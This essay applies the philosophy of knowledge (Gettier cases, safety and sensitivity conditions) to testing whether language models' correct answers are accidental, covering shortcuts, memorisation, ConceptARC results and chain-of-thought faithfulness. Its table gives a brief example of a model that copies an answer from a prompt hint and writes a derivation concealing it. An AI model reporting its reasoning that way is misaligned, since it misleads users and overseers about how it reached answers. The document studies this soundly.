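# Right answers for wrong reasons: testing whether an AI model's correct answer is an accident

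## What it means to be right for the wrong reasons

An answer is right for the wrong reasons when it is correct but whatever produced it has no suitable connection to what makes it correct. Philosophers of knowledge have long studied such accidents, and their standard example is a stopped clock. A person glances at a clock, not knowing that it stopped at 8:14, and believes that it is 8:14, which happens to be the correct time. The belief is true, yet hardly anyone would say that the person knows the time. The same doubt now arises about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The science journalist John Pavlus raised it in a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

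The clock example is Bertrand Russell's. In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), he called it the stock example of a true belief that is not knowledge. The time of 8:14 comes from a retelling by Vandenburgh (2023) in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. Russell did not try to show that the belief was also reasonable. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, follows the philosopher Israel Scheffler in observing that a reason for the belief is easy to add. The clock might have just come back from a repairer who promised that it was in perfect working order.

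The addition matters because of a well-known account of knowledge as justified true belief, on which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good grounds for believing it. Requiring good grounds excludes lucky guesses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William tosses a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. If it does, he was right but did not know. The person with the newly repaired clock does have good grounds and meets all three conditions, but still seems to lack knowledge.

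Edmund Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) made this problem famous. In one of its two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, without knowing it. His conclusion is true, and he deduced it correctly from strong evidence, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, and he believes it because of the coins in Jones's. Philosophers now call a justified belief that is true by luck a Gettier case. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a similar case around the year 770, in which thirsty travellers walk towards a mirage and happen to find water under a rock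 when they get there.

One way to explain what has gone wrong is to consider nearby possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could have gone, and a nearby one differs from what actually happened only in some respect that could easily have been different. If the person had looked at the clock six minutes later, at 8:20, they would still have believed that it was 8:14, and would have been wrong. If Smith had spent two of his coins on the way to the interview, he would still have believed that the successful man had ten coins in his pocket, but Smith was the successful man and would have had only eight. Philosophers have built two conditions on this idea. Safety requires that the believer could not easily have been wrong, and sensitivity requires that the believer would not have held the belief had it been false.

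### What a language model does

A language model takes a text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to produce an answer of any length. To compute these likelihoods, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many successive layers.

Training, rather than a programmer, produces the rules that turn one layer's numbers into the next. It repeatedly adjusts the model until its predictions fit a huge body of text and, in later stages, until its answers score well. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research summary from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that the strategies a model learns this way are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word, and that even its developers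 do not understand most of these strategies.

Many current models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Pavlus dates the practice to 2022, when researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and maths problems when prompted to "think step by step". Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to do this without prompting. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes them as models that show their working. But a chain of thought is just more output, which the model then takes in again as input. It can shape the answer, but it is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind it. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, concludes that the chain of thought is not a complete account of that computation.

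The usual way to grade a model is by accuracy, the share of test questions on which its answer matches the key. Accuracy doesn't take into account how the model reached its answers. In an example adapted from Vandenburgh, 2% of patients have a disease. A model that always answers "healthy" is correct for 98% of patients, even though its answers don't depend on who is ill.

Accuracy can also overstate the ability of a model that does have some. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The team also asked for the rule in words. OpenAI's o3, which received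 the grids as text, produced the correct grid for 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that either missed the idea behind the puzzle or did not fit the examples, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids. The human figure is uncertain because roughly 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify.

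A later study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), tests models on ten grids per puzzle instead of asking for the rule. It uses 1,600 new puzzles of the same type. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. More than three in five of the best model's correct grids therefore came from puzzles where it got at least one other grid wrong. Some of those errors are probably slips in applying a rule the model had found, while others may come from a rule that works only some of the time. The study also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, cluster together inside the models even when their rules differ considerably, which is evidence against the idea that models only match surface patterns.

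### How a model can be right by accident

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* lists several ways people can be right by accident, including guessing, wishful thinking, false premises, fallacious reasoning, and testimony that was meant to mislead but turned out to be true. For a model, the most important ways are following a shortcut, recalling or being given the answer, and making errors that cancel out.

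A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training or test data but does not make that answer right. Vandenburgh takes an example from DeGrave and colleagues (2021). A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays, taking the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. The collections also differ in how much space the images leave above the patient's shoulders, and the model learns to use that difference. It does extremely well on the test, but its result for a new patient depends partly on how the patient is positioned. This differs from the luck in Russell's case because the X-ray model's method is itself at fault, while reading a clock is a good method and only the clock was faulty.

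Some of the ConceptARC rules are like this. In one puzzle, the right output is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. The rule fits the examples and gives the correct grid, but the values are arbitrary code numbers for colours, so with different numbering it could pick the wrong colour. In another puzzle, where the idea was to remove the top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by colour code. That rule also fitted the examples, but it produced the wrong grid.

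Beger and colleagues reasonably call such rules unintended rather than incorrect. Many rules can fit a handful of examples, so a "wrong" reason in this kind of puzzle is one the designers did not have in mind. The X-ray model's reason, however, is clearly wrong, because the space above a patient's shoulders has nothing to do with infection.

The second route is recalling the answer or being given it. The question may have been in the model's training data, or the user may have accidentally revealed the expected answer in the prompt. The original ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, and Mondorf and colleagues note that nobody can rule out that recent models were trained on them.

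A correct answer recalled from memory is not always an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from the philosopher Colin Radford in which Albert, in a history quiz, correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he learned the date once and never forgot it, and Radford holds that he knows it. Remembering a good source is a sound way to answer a question of fact, but not a problem the solver is meant to work out, because the solver may give the same remembered answer after someone has changed the numbers.

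Errors can also cancel. Suppose a model has to work out the length of a train journey that starts at 9:40 and ends at 11:10. It misreads both times as ten minutes earlier and answers ninety minutes, which is right. If it had misread only one of them, its answer would have been wrong. Sometimes a single bad step is enough to produce a right answer by luck. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) reports two runs of Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 on the same puzzle. In the puzzle, a card is near a cat 90% of the time, and the cat makes a statement that may be a lie. On the first run, the model relied mainly on the frequency and reached the correct conclusion by incorrect reasoning. On the second, it believed the cat and got the answer wrong. Two runs of one puzzle are only anecdotal evidence, but they clearly illustrate how a model can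 be right for the wrong reasons.

### Two questions that people run together

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful when it correctly reports what produced the answer. Whether the reasoning is faithful is a separate question from whether the answer is connected to what makes it right, and an answer can pass either test while failing the other.

Succeeding by luck is easy to confuse with succeeding and explaining it badly. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) treats correct actions with incorrect explanations as a form of luck, and compares them to Gettier cases. But in a Gettier case, the belief is not properly connected to the fact that makes it true. A bad explanation shows only that the explanation doesn't match the action, which may still rest on ability. Most people can catch a ball and few can explain how they do it, but we don't conclude that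 they caught it by luck. The comparison with Gettier would hold only if the success itself had come about by chance, and a bad explanation does not establish that.

In the opposite combination, a model openly states a poor reason, as Claude did with its rule for the middle colour. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids followed from their stated rules in over 90% of the cases examined. The models gave these rules in their answers, not in the chain of thought, but the same point applies to the chain of thought. The table shows Claude's rule beside an example of each of the other combinations.

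| | The written reasoning reports what produced the answer | The written reasoning does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is connected to what makes it right** | A model adds up a bill item by item and writes down the sums it used. | A model adds two numbers by a sound method of its own and writes that it "carried the one". |
| **The answer is right by accident** | A model writes that it sorted the colour codes and took the second smallest, which happens to be the middle colour. | A model copies the answer from a hint in the prompt and writes a tidy derivation that never mentions the hint. |

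A reader who has only a correct answer and a clean derivation cannot tell the top left cell from the bottom right one.

### Why the question matters now

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Pavlus accepts that result, along with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but reports that researchers still disagree about what the models are doing. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University has a working hypothesis he calls "approximate retrieval", in which a model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Its chain of thought, he suggests, mainly helps to bring up suitable text from what it absorbed in training. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, saying that the model reasons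 as a human would and that anyone can look at the chain of thought OpenAI released for the unit distance proof. Pavlus points out that OpenAI released a rewritten summary, which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

The dispute matters very little for the proof itself, because a proof sets out the reasons why its conclusion is true, and mathematicians can check it without knowing how anyone came up with it. Bubeck would rather talk about what the models can do, which is reasonable in mathematics. It is much less reasonable for a diagnosis that no one can confirm for years, or for the next thousand questions that nobody has time to check, because the user then has to rely on how the model reaches its answers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, one of Beger's co-authors, grants that reasoning models work. But she told Pavlus that "you want the right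 answer for the right reason", because otherwise there is no basis for trusting the models outside the fields where someone can check the result.

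## Safety and sensitivity as tests of a model's answer

Robert Nozick gave the sensitivity condition its best-known form in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), where he described knowledge as belief that tracks the truth. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, lists his four requirements for a person to know a statement p:

1. p is true.
2. The person believes p.
3. If p were not true, the person would not believe p.
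4. If p were true, the person would believe p.

The third requirement, sensitivity, and the fourth, adherence, are counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would happen if something were the case. Nozick interprets them through possible worlds. Sensitivity requires that the person not believe p in the closest worlds where p is false. Adherence requires that the person still believe p in nearby worlds where p is true. Someone who relies on the stopped clock satisfies adherence but not sensitivity.

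Nozick revised his third requirement to handle the case of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. She surely knows that he is well. But if he had been ill, he would have stayed at home and the family would have told her that he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. Her belief therefore fails the requirement as first stated. The revised requirement holds the method constant. If the grandson were ill and she used the same method, looking at him, she would not come to believe by that method that he was well. Nozick qualified adherence in the same way.

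Ernest Sosa proposed safety in 1999 as a rival to sensitivity. He called a belief safe if the person "would believe that p only if it were so that p" (quoted in Hirvelä 2019, *Global Safety*). To test for safety, one starts from the worlds where the person holds the belief and checks whether it is true there, which reverses the order of the sensitivity test.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares Timothy Williamson's and Duncan Pritchard's versions of the condition. For Williamson, a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case, and a single error in any close case rules out knowledge. Pritchard's more lenient version requires the belief to be true in all the very closest worlds where the person forms it in the same way, but only in most of the other nearby ones. He reasons that luck comes in degrees. For example,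 someone a sniper's bullet misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone it misses by a metre.

Safety and sensitivity are different conditions, even though they look equivalent. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", but this rule, called contraposition, fails for counterfactuals. The philosopher David Lewis gives an example. Suppose that Olga went to a party and Boris stayed away because she was there. It can be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But if Olga had stayed at home, Boris would have gone, so the contrapositive is false. The two statements can differ in truth because the closest worlds where Boris goes are not the closest worlds where Olga stays at home.

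A belief can likewise be safe without being sensitive. An example is a person's belief that they are not a brain in a vat, fed with artificial experiences. No nearby world contains such brains, so the belief is safe. But it is not sensitive, because in the distant world where the person is a brain in a vat, they would still believe they weren't.

### From possible worlds to test questions

Nobody can visit another possible world, but anyone can ask a model another question. Let q be the original question, a the model's correct answer, and N the neighbourhood, the set of varied cases that the tester counts as close to q. If q is how long a train journey takes from 9:40 to 11:10, then a is ninety minutes. Moving both times half an hour later gives an answer-preserving variant, while moving only the arrival to 11:25 gives an answer-changing one. For each case in N, let r be the right answer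 and m the answer the model gives. The conditions then become shares that a tester can count:

- **Safety** is the share of the cases answered a in which a is right, or P(r = a | m = a).
- **Sensitivity** is the share of the cases where a is wrong in which the model does not say a, or P(m ≠ a | r ≠ a).
- **Adherence** is the share of the cases where a is right in which the model says a, or P(m = a | r = a).
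- **Global safety** is the share of all cases in which the model's answer is right, whatever that answer is, or P(m = r).

The vertical bar means "given that". People who evaluate classifiers use these quantities under other names: safety is precision, sensitivity is specificity, adherence is recall, and global safety is accuracy over N. The names can be confusing because doctors use "sensitivity" for recall, which is adherence here.

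If someone glances at the stopped clock once a minute from 8:07 to 8:21, it shows 8:14 all fifteen times and is right once, so the safety of that answer is 1 in 15, or about 7%. Its sensitivity is zero, because the clock still shows 8:14 in all fourteen cases where the time is different. Its adherence is 1 out of 1, or 100%. A working clock would score 100% on all four measures.

This is one possible translation, and it departs from the philosophers' versions. It gives a percentage instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A follower of Williamson would insist on 100% safety, and a follower of Pritchard would give the nearest cases more weight. Nozick considered only the closest worlds where p is false, while the share above averages over every case in N where a is wrong. The philosophers also ask about one fixed statement, whereas "ninety minutes" is a different statement about each journey.

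Sherrilyn Roush's 2005 probabilistic version of Nozick's theory is closest to this translation. As Roush (2020) summarises it in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, the person must be highly likely to believe p given that p is true, and highly likely not to believe p given that p is false. These conditions are adherence and sensitivity with a probability threshold, which *Tracking the Evidence* sets at 0.95. Roush calls this form schematic because a single conditional probability doesn't capture how a person is disposed to respond. Her full definition requires the conditions to hold across a set of probability functions, so a test on one neighbourhood checks only the schematic form.

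*Tracking and Statistical Knowledge* presents it as one advantage of Roush's account that she does not have to rank possible worlds by similarity. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2005 book, *Tracking Truth*, is less favorable, and treats her approach as typical of a fashion for reducing everything, including conditionals, to probabilities. With or without that approach, whoever writes the variants for testing a model still has to judge similarity when deciding which ones are close.

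### Two models and a hundred variants

Suppose a tester writes 80 answer-preserving and 20 answer-changing variants of a question whose correct answer is *a*. Model A answers *a* every time. Model B gets 72 of the 80 right and 18 of the 20. It answers *a* in its two errors on the answer-changing variants and something else in its eight errors on the answer-preserving ones. B therefore answers *a* 74 times and is right in 72 of them.

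The lower half of the table shows the results for a 98 to 2 mix, assuming each model behaves as before. B's figures are averages over many such sets.

| | Safety | Sensitivity | Adherence | Global safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80 preserving, 20 changing** | | | | |
| Model A | 80% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Model B | 97% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **98 preserving, 2 changing** | | | | |
| Model A | 98% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
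| Model B | 99.8% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model A's answer doesn't depend on the question, yet with the second mix its safety is 98% and its accuracy is well above B's. The tester raised both numbers by including fewer cases in which A could go wrong. A's sensitivity stays at zero under any mix with at least one answer-changing case.

Roush explains why the measures behave differently. Safety is a posterior probability, the chance that an answer is right given that the model gave it, so it depends on how often a is right in the first place. Sensitivity and adherence come from likelihoods, the chance of each answer given the facts, so changing the ratio of preserving to changing variants does not affect them.

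She illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Adler, in which one widget in a thousand is defective. Jones checks every widget with a detector that errs three times in a thousand. Smith approves every widget without looking and correctly points out that he makes fewer mistakes, about 1,000 in a million widgets compared with Jones's 3,000. But Smith lets all 1,000 defective widgets through, while Jones lets through about three. In the terms used here, the verdict "this one is fine" has 99.7% sensitivity when Jones gives it and none when Smith does. Jones's verdict is also safer, since only about three of her roughly 996,000 approvals are wrong. Smith does better on accuracy and, because he approves every good widget, on adherence.

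Roush does not conclude that Jones's method is better for every purpose. Jones also rejects nearly 3,000 good widgets, which could matter more to a manufacturer than 1,000 faulty ones. If the widgets were N95 masks for health workers, the faulty ones would matter more. Neither sensitivity nor adherence measures how bad each kind of error is.

High sensitivity does not guarantee safety either. Suppose a is right in only ten of the 1,010 cases in a neighbourhood, and a model says a in all ten and in 50 of the other 1,000. Its sensitivity is 95% and its adherence 100%, but it is right in only ten of the 60 cases where it says a, so its safety is 17%. Screening for a rare disease produces many false alarms for the same reason, even with a good test.

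Global safety detects a failure that safety, sensitivity and adherence do not. Sensitivity requires only that the model stop giving its original answer when that answer becomes wrong, so it can pass by giving a different wrong answer. If a model solves the original journey and all its answer-preserving variants but replies "two hours" to every answer-changing one, it could score 100% on those three measures while getting most or all of the changed journeys wrong.

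### Answers that could not have been wrong

In mathematics, the original safety and sensitivity conditions would pass a model that reached a correct answer by picking at random. Suppose a model picks 408 at random as the answer to 17 × 24. The product could not have been anything else, so the statement that 17 × 24 = 408 is true in every possible world. Safety holds trivially, since the statement is true wherever anyone believes it. Sensitivity also holds on the standard reading of counterfactuals, because there is no world where the statement is false and the model accepts it. Collin (2018) derives both results formally in *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths*.

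The standard examples involve calculators. In Hirvelä's example, Paige enters 12 × 13 and reads 156, unaware that her calculator is broken and producing numbers at random. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, describe a calculator that outputs "prime" for every number entered. Sam happens to enter 131,071, which is prime.

Nozick accepted that his condition could not cover necessary truths, and Pritchard at first limited his own account to truths that could have been otherwise. Hirvelä argues that this limit does not go far enough, using a case from John Greco. Fred, who is colour-blind, looks at a frog and believes that it is green. Every frog in the area is green for evolutionary reasons, and no other kind could easily have got there. The frog could have been another colour, but not in any nearby world, so Fred's belief is safe even though he can't tell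 green from red.

The shares defined above have a similar problem. If N contains only "17 × 24", asked repeatedly, the safety of 408 is 100% as long as the model gives that answer at least once. Its sensitivity is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the number of cases where 408 is wrong, which is zero. *Tracking and Statistical Knowledge* likewise lists events of probability zero as one of the technical problems for Roush's account. If N also includes 17 × 25 and 18 × 24, the answer 408 can be wrong, so its sensitivity is defined.

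Philosophers have proposed a similar repair, which also considers other statements that the same method might have produced. In Pritchard's example, someone decides by tossing a coin that 2 + 2 = 4. That belief could not be false, but the coin could easily have led them to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. His later version of safety therefore covers every belief that the person might easily have formed on the same basis. Williamson's version covers any statement close to the original that the person believes on a close basis. The idea of global safety comes from this repair.

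Hirvelä objects that Williamson never makes clear what makes two statements close, and that on most readings a necessary truth is not close to any falsehood. His own version requires that the person, using the same generally sound method, could not easily have reached a false answer to the question they were trying to answer. Paige fails this test because her calculator could easily have shown a wrong product. Errors about other questions don't count. In another of his cases, Sofia looks at a bowl in which the apples are real and the other fruits are plastic. She could easily be wrong about what is in the bowl, but she still knows that there is a bowl on the table.

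This restriction makes the test too lenient for models. If Sam wants to know only whether 131,071 is prime, the calculator that always outputs "prime" will never give him a wrong answer to that question, so he passes. A model that has merely memorised 408 as the answer to 17 × 24 also passes. A tester has to ask about other numbers to expose the calculator or the model. Only about one in twelve whole numbers around 131,071 is prime, so the calculator would soon be wrong.

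Nenad Miščević suggested changing the answerer instead. As Collin quotes him, someone who knows a necessary truth would still believe it if they had formed the belief "in a slightly different way or with slightly changed cognitive apparatus". For a model, that could mean retraining it from a different random starting point or slightly altering its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A lucky guess would probably not survive such changes. But this is a form of adherence, because it requires only that the true belief persist. Ten models that had all memorised 408 from the same web page would agree as well as ten that could multiply. In *Lucky Math*, Suster (2017) prefers to ask how easily a belief could be false given how the person formed it.

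Roland and Cogburn argue that widening the set of statements doesn't solve the problem. They imagine that Sam's calculator is broken but a benevolent demon makes it show only correct answers. Sam could not easily get any sum wrong, so he also meets the widened condition. A defender of safety might reply that the demon could have behaved differently. Roland and Cogburn answer that safety theorists define a method partly by facts outside the person's awareness, which would make the demon part of the method. It is hard to exclude the demon from the method without also excluding a working calculator's circuits. Collin makes a similar objection with a magic 8-ball that shows only necessary truths.

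These cases are a bigger problem for a theory of knowledge than for a test. A person who needs correct sums can rely on the demon's calculator as long as the demon stays. But the test result applies to the calculator and the demon together, and a tester who does not know about the demon will attribute the result to the calculator alone.

Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, questions whether any rule can pick out the right set of neighbouring statements. He compares two cases. In the first, Roger's friend Novak works for the British intelligence service MI6 and is reliable on every topic except one: he wrongly believes that MI6 keeps brains in vats. To hide this, he tells Roger that it doesn't, which is true. Roger is right by luck, but no nearby statement about MI6 would show that. The only belief Roger could easily get wrong is that Novak believes what he says.

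In the second case, which Zhao adapts from Jennifer Lackey, a creationist teacher called Stella prepares a lesson on human evolution from reliable sources. Her school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches. Most philosophers would say that her pupils come to know the facts about evolution, yet they too could easily be wrong about what their informant believes. A safety theorist who counts beliefs about the informant must therefore deny that the pupils gain knowledge from the lesson, while one who doesn't count them must accept Roger's lucky belief as safe. Zhao concludes that either rule gets one of the two cases wrong.

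A tester does not need a rule that works for every case, but must say which variants the test covers. Zhao's first case also shows that a neighbourhood can miss a lie. Asking Novak a hundred more questions about MI6 would show that he is usually right, but not that he was lying about this one.

### Which cases are close

The amount the input has changed is a poor measure of how close a possible world is, as Vandenburgh explains for X-ray images. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel might be different, but hardly anything else about the world would be. If someone had hacked the hospital's records and given a healthy patient an exact copy of a sick patient's image, the images would be identical, but that world is remote because a great deal would have had to happen first. Similarly, in text, changing 24 to 25 in a multiplication alters only one character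 but changes the right answer, while a complete rewording can leave the answer as it was.

Which cases count as close also depends on the surroundings. In a case that Alvin Goldman made famous in 1976, a man drives through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. His eyesight is good and he has the right reason for his belief, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. If there are nine fakes for every real barn, the safety of his belief is 10%. In an ordinary county, it would be nearly 100%.

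Vandenburgh gives a similar medical example, a detector that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose it flags every patient with either disease and nobody else. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients, one SARS patient and 899 people with neither disease, 100 of its 101 Covid diagnoses are right, so its safety is 99%. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients, 50 SARS patients and 850 people with neither disease, only 100 of the same detector's 150 Covid diagnoses are right, so its safety is 67%.

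The sensitivity of the diagnosis falls much less, from 99.9% to 94%, because most patients without Covid are healthy and the detector clears them. But if the tester includes only Covid and SARS patients in the neighbourhood, sensitivity is zero. Sensitivity depends on which wrong cases the tester includes, though not on how many cases of each kind there are overall. A high figure may mean only that the wrong cases were easy to tell apart from the original case.

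Vandenburgh suggests that a situation is nearby if it is likely enough, given the model's output, in the setting where people use the model. On this view, a SARS patient is a nearby possibility in the second hospital but hardly in the first. He treats deliberate attacks the same way. Researchers have shown that changing a single pixel can change how a model classifies an image, but this makes the model's answers unsafe only where someone is likely to make such a change.

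This is a sensible standard for safety, but a realistic neighbourhood may contain too few variants that change the correct answer to measure sensitivity well. If only two of 100 variants do, the measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A tester can instead estimate safety on a realistic mix and sensitivity on a separate, larger set of answer-changing variants, including the ones hardest to tell apart from the original.

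The philosophical literature offers little help in drawing the boundary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against expecting a precise answer about which worlds are close, and Williamson holds that judgements about which cases are similar depend partly on judgements about knowledge. A tester who judged similarity that way could exclude any variant the model failed by calling it dissimilar. Testers therefore need to fix N before seeing the results.

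### What counts as the same method

Nozick, Sosa and their successors all hold the method constant, so they need to say when two beliefs come from the same method. Barrington shows that the results of their tests depend heavily on how the method is described. The grandmother's method could be described as eyesight, looking at her grandson, or looking at family members at 11:20 on a Thursday morning. If the description is too broad, it covers situations in which her method would mislead her. If it is as narrow as watching him run about energetically, holding the method constant means that he runs about energetically even when he is ill. She could then never detect his illness, and if all methods were described this narrowly, no belief would be sensitive.

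A description is too narrow if it specifies the model's exact weights, the exact prompt and the same random choice at every word, because the model would then always produce the same answer, leaving nothing to test. "Asking a language model" is too broad, because it would count other models' mistakes against this one. A tester has several reasonable options between these extremes.

The most common approach is to keep the model's weights and general instructions fixed and change only the question. But the model usually picks each word partly at random, a process called sampling, so its answer to the same question can vary. If it answers correctly in six runs out of ten, a single correct run was partly luck. The tester can count this randomness as part of the variation and run each version of the question several times.

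Another decision is how much of the model's surroundings to include in the test. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, analyses an "arrangement", meaning the model together with the prompts, records, tools and reviewers active for a given task. He draws its boundary by cause and effect, so nothing outside it can correct the output. He uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick does, but his unit of analysis is useful here. A model that can run code and see an error message is a different arrangement from the same model without that tool, so testing one does not test the other. By this standard, the demon is part of the arrangement that produces Sam's sums.

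Including too much detail in the description of the method can hide luck, however. In a case that Hirvelä adapts from Goldman, Tom takes a thermometer at random from a box and correctly reads his temperature. He doesn't know that all the other thermometers in the box are faulty. He could not easily have been wrong if his method is using that particular thermometer, but he very easily could have been if his method is using a thermometer from the box. The same issue would arise for a chatbot service that sent each question to one of several models, only one of which could answer it reliably. The user's method would be asking the service, whichever model answered.

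The hardest thing to hold constant is how the model reaches its answer. The same model might recall the answer to a familiar multiplication and calculate the answer to an unfamiliar one. If a tester changes 17 × 24 to 17 × 26 and the model correctly answers 442, this shows that it can calculate, but not that it calculated its earlier answer, 408.

Philosophers disagree about where Nozick's sensitivity condition should mention the method used to form a belief, and the choice can change whether a belief passes. Zhao's *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in the Sensitivity Subjunctives* describes a grandmother who looks at her grandson and correctly believes he is well, though her eyesight is too poor to tell a healthy grandson from a sick one. If he were ill, he would stay away and she would rely on her family's word. One version of the condition requires only that, in the closest world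 where he is ill, she does not believe by looking that he is well. She passes, because in that world she does not look at him. The other version requires that she would not believe he is well if he were ill and she did look at him, and she fails. Zhao regards her actual belief as lucky, so the second version gives the better verdict here.

Simply changing the numbers in a question corresponds to the first version. The model may switch from recall to calculation, in which case its success on the new question is no evidence of the route that produced the old answer. The second version would require the model to use the same route on the new question. A tester who sees only questions and answers can hold the weights, instructions and tools constant, but cannot tell whether the route stayed the same.

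## Philosophical objections to the two conditions, and rival accounts

A belief can meet the safety condition and still be true by luck. Vandenburgh retells two examples in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*. In the first, from Pritchard's *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012), someone reads a broken thermometer while a hidden helper keeps the room at whatever temperature the thermometer shows. In the second, from Hiller and Neta (2007), the broken thermometer measures a volatile substance that would have exploded at any other temperature. Both beliefs are safe because neither could easily have been false, but it is hard to accept that anyone can learn the temperature from a broken thermometer.

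The exploding substance resembles Greco's green frog, since the fact could not easily have been different. The hidden helper raises a new problem, because the helper changes the room's temperature to match the thermometer, which should be responding to the temperature. Suppose an office chatbot names a room at random whenever someone asks where a meeting is, and a colleague quietly moves each meeting to the room it named. The chatbot's answer is then right in every case, so safety, sensitivity, adherence and global safety all come out at 100%. These percentages measure how often the chatbot's answer matches the right answer, but not which of the two depends on the other. To find that out, a tester has to keep each meeting in a set room and stop the colleague from moving it, and the chatbot's answers will then usually be wrong.

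Piller, in *Beware of Safety*, thinks that the safety condition gets the relation between belief and world backwards. People look for shoes that fit their feet rather than cutting their feet to fit their shoes. Similarly, someone with a question takes the world as fixed and looks for a belief that fits it. Safety instead takes the belief as the starting point and requires that the world would continue to match it. Piller argues that nobody has a reason to care about that. People want to be safe from error, which means being able to get the right answer, whatever it is, and they achieve this by being sensitive to the relevant distinctions.

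Being safe from error is close to what the previous section called global safety, and it describes well what a developer wants from a model. But a user deciding whether to act on an answer starts from that answer, so it makes sense for them to ask how likely that particular answer is to be right.

### Known but unsafe

Other cases suggest that a person can know something without believing it safely. The best known is Juan Comesaña's Halloween party (2005). Andy's house is hard to find, so Judy stands at a crossroads and directs the guests. Andy does not want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the usual directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to Adam's house. Juan nearly dresses up as Michael but decides against it, and Judy tells him where the party is. He seems to know where it is, but if he had worn the costume, he would have believed the same thing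 and been wrong, because the party would have moved.

Bogardus replies in *Knowledge Under Threat* that the danger to Juan passed just before he formed his belief, so it does not follow that he formed it unsafely. Bogardus then offers a case where the danger persists. A working atomic clock shows the right time, but a nearby radioactive isotope could decay at any moment and stop it.

In *Saving safety from counterexamples*, Grundmann (2020) defends safety against such cases. In his view, a method can include external conditions, such as those of observation, and a test of safety should hold these constant. He accepts that the choice of conditions needs a good reason, since otherwise a defender of safety could hold constant any condition whose change would have caused an error.

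Grundmann rejects an easier defence, that the world where Juan wears the costume differs from the actual one in too many ways to count as close. In that world Judy makes a phone call, the party moves, and so on, but all these differences follow from one small change. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war, and nobody thinks this claim is false just because a war would change so much. Likewise, changing one name in a test prompt may change a dozen later facts without making the new case remote.

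Suppose a model reads a conference website and correctly reports the venue. The organisers almost moved the event that morning, and if they had, the website would have been out of date for a day. If the tester counts that possibility as close, the answer gets a poor safety score although the model did nothing wrong. The score is still useful to someone about to book a train, but it doesn't show whether the weakness is in the model or the website. A tester can find out by checking whether the model's answer matches the website in every variant, including those where the website is wrong.

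### Predictions and red barns

Sensitivity has trouble with ordinary predictions. In an example from Sosa, someone in a tall building drops a bag of rubbish down the chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. Surely they know this. But if the bag had snagged on the way down, they would still have believed it. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, gives a similar case about a glass of ice cubes left outside for four hours on a very hot day. The person who left it knows the ice cubes have melted, but would still believe it if someone had secretly put the glass in the fridge. Holding the method constant helped with Nozick's grandmother case, but it doesn't help here, because the person would have used the same method anyway.

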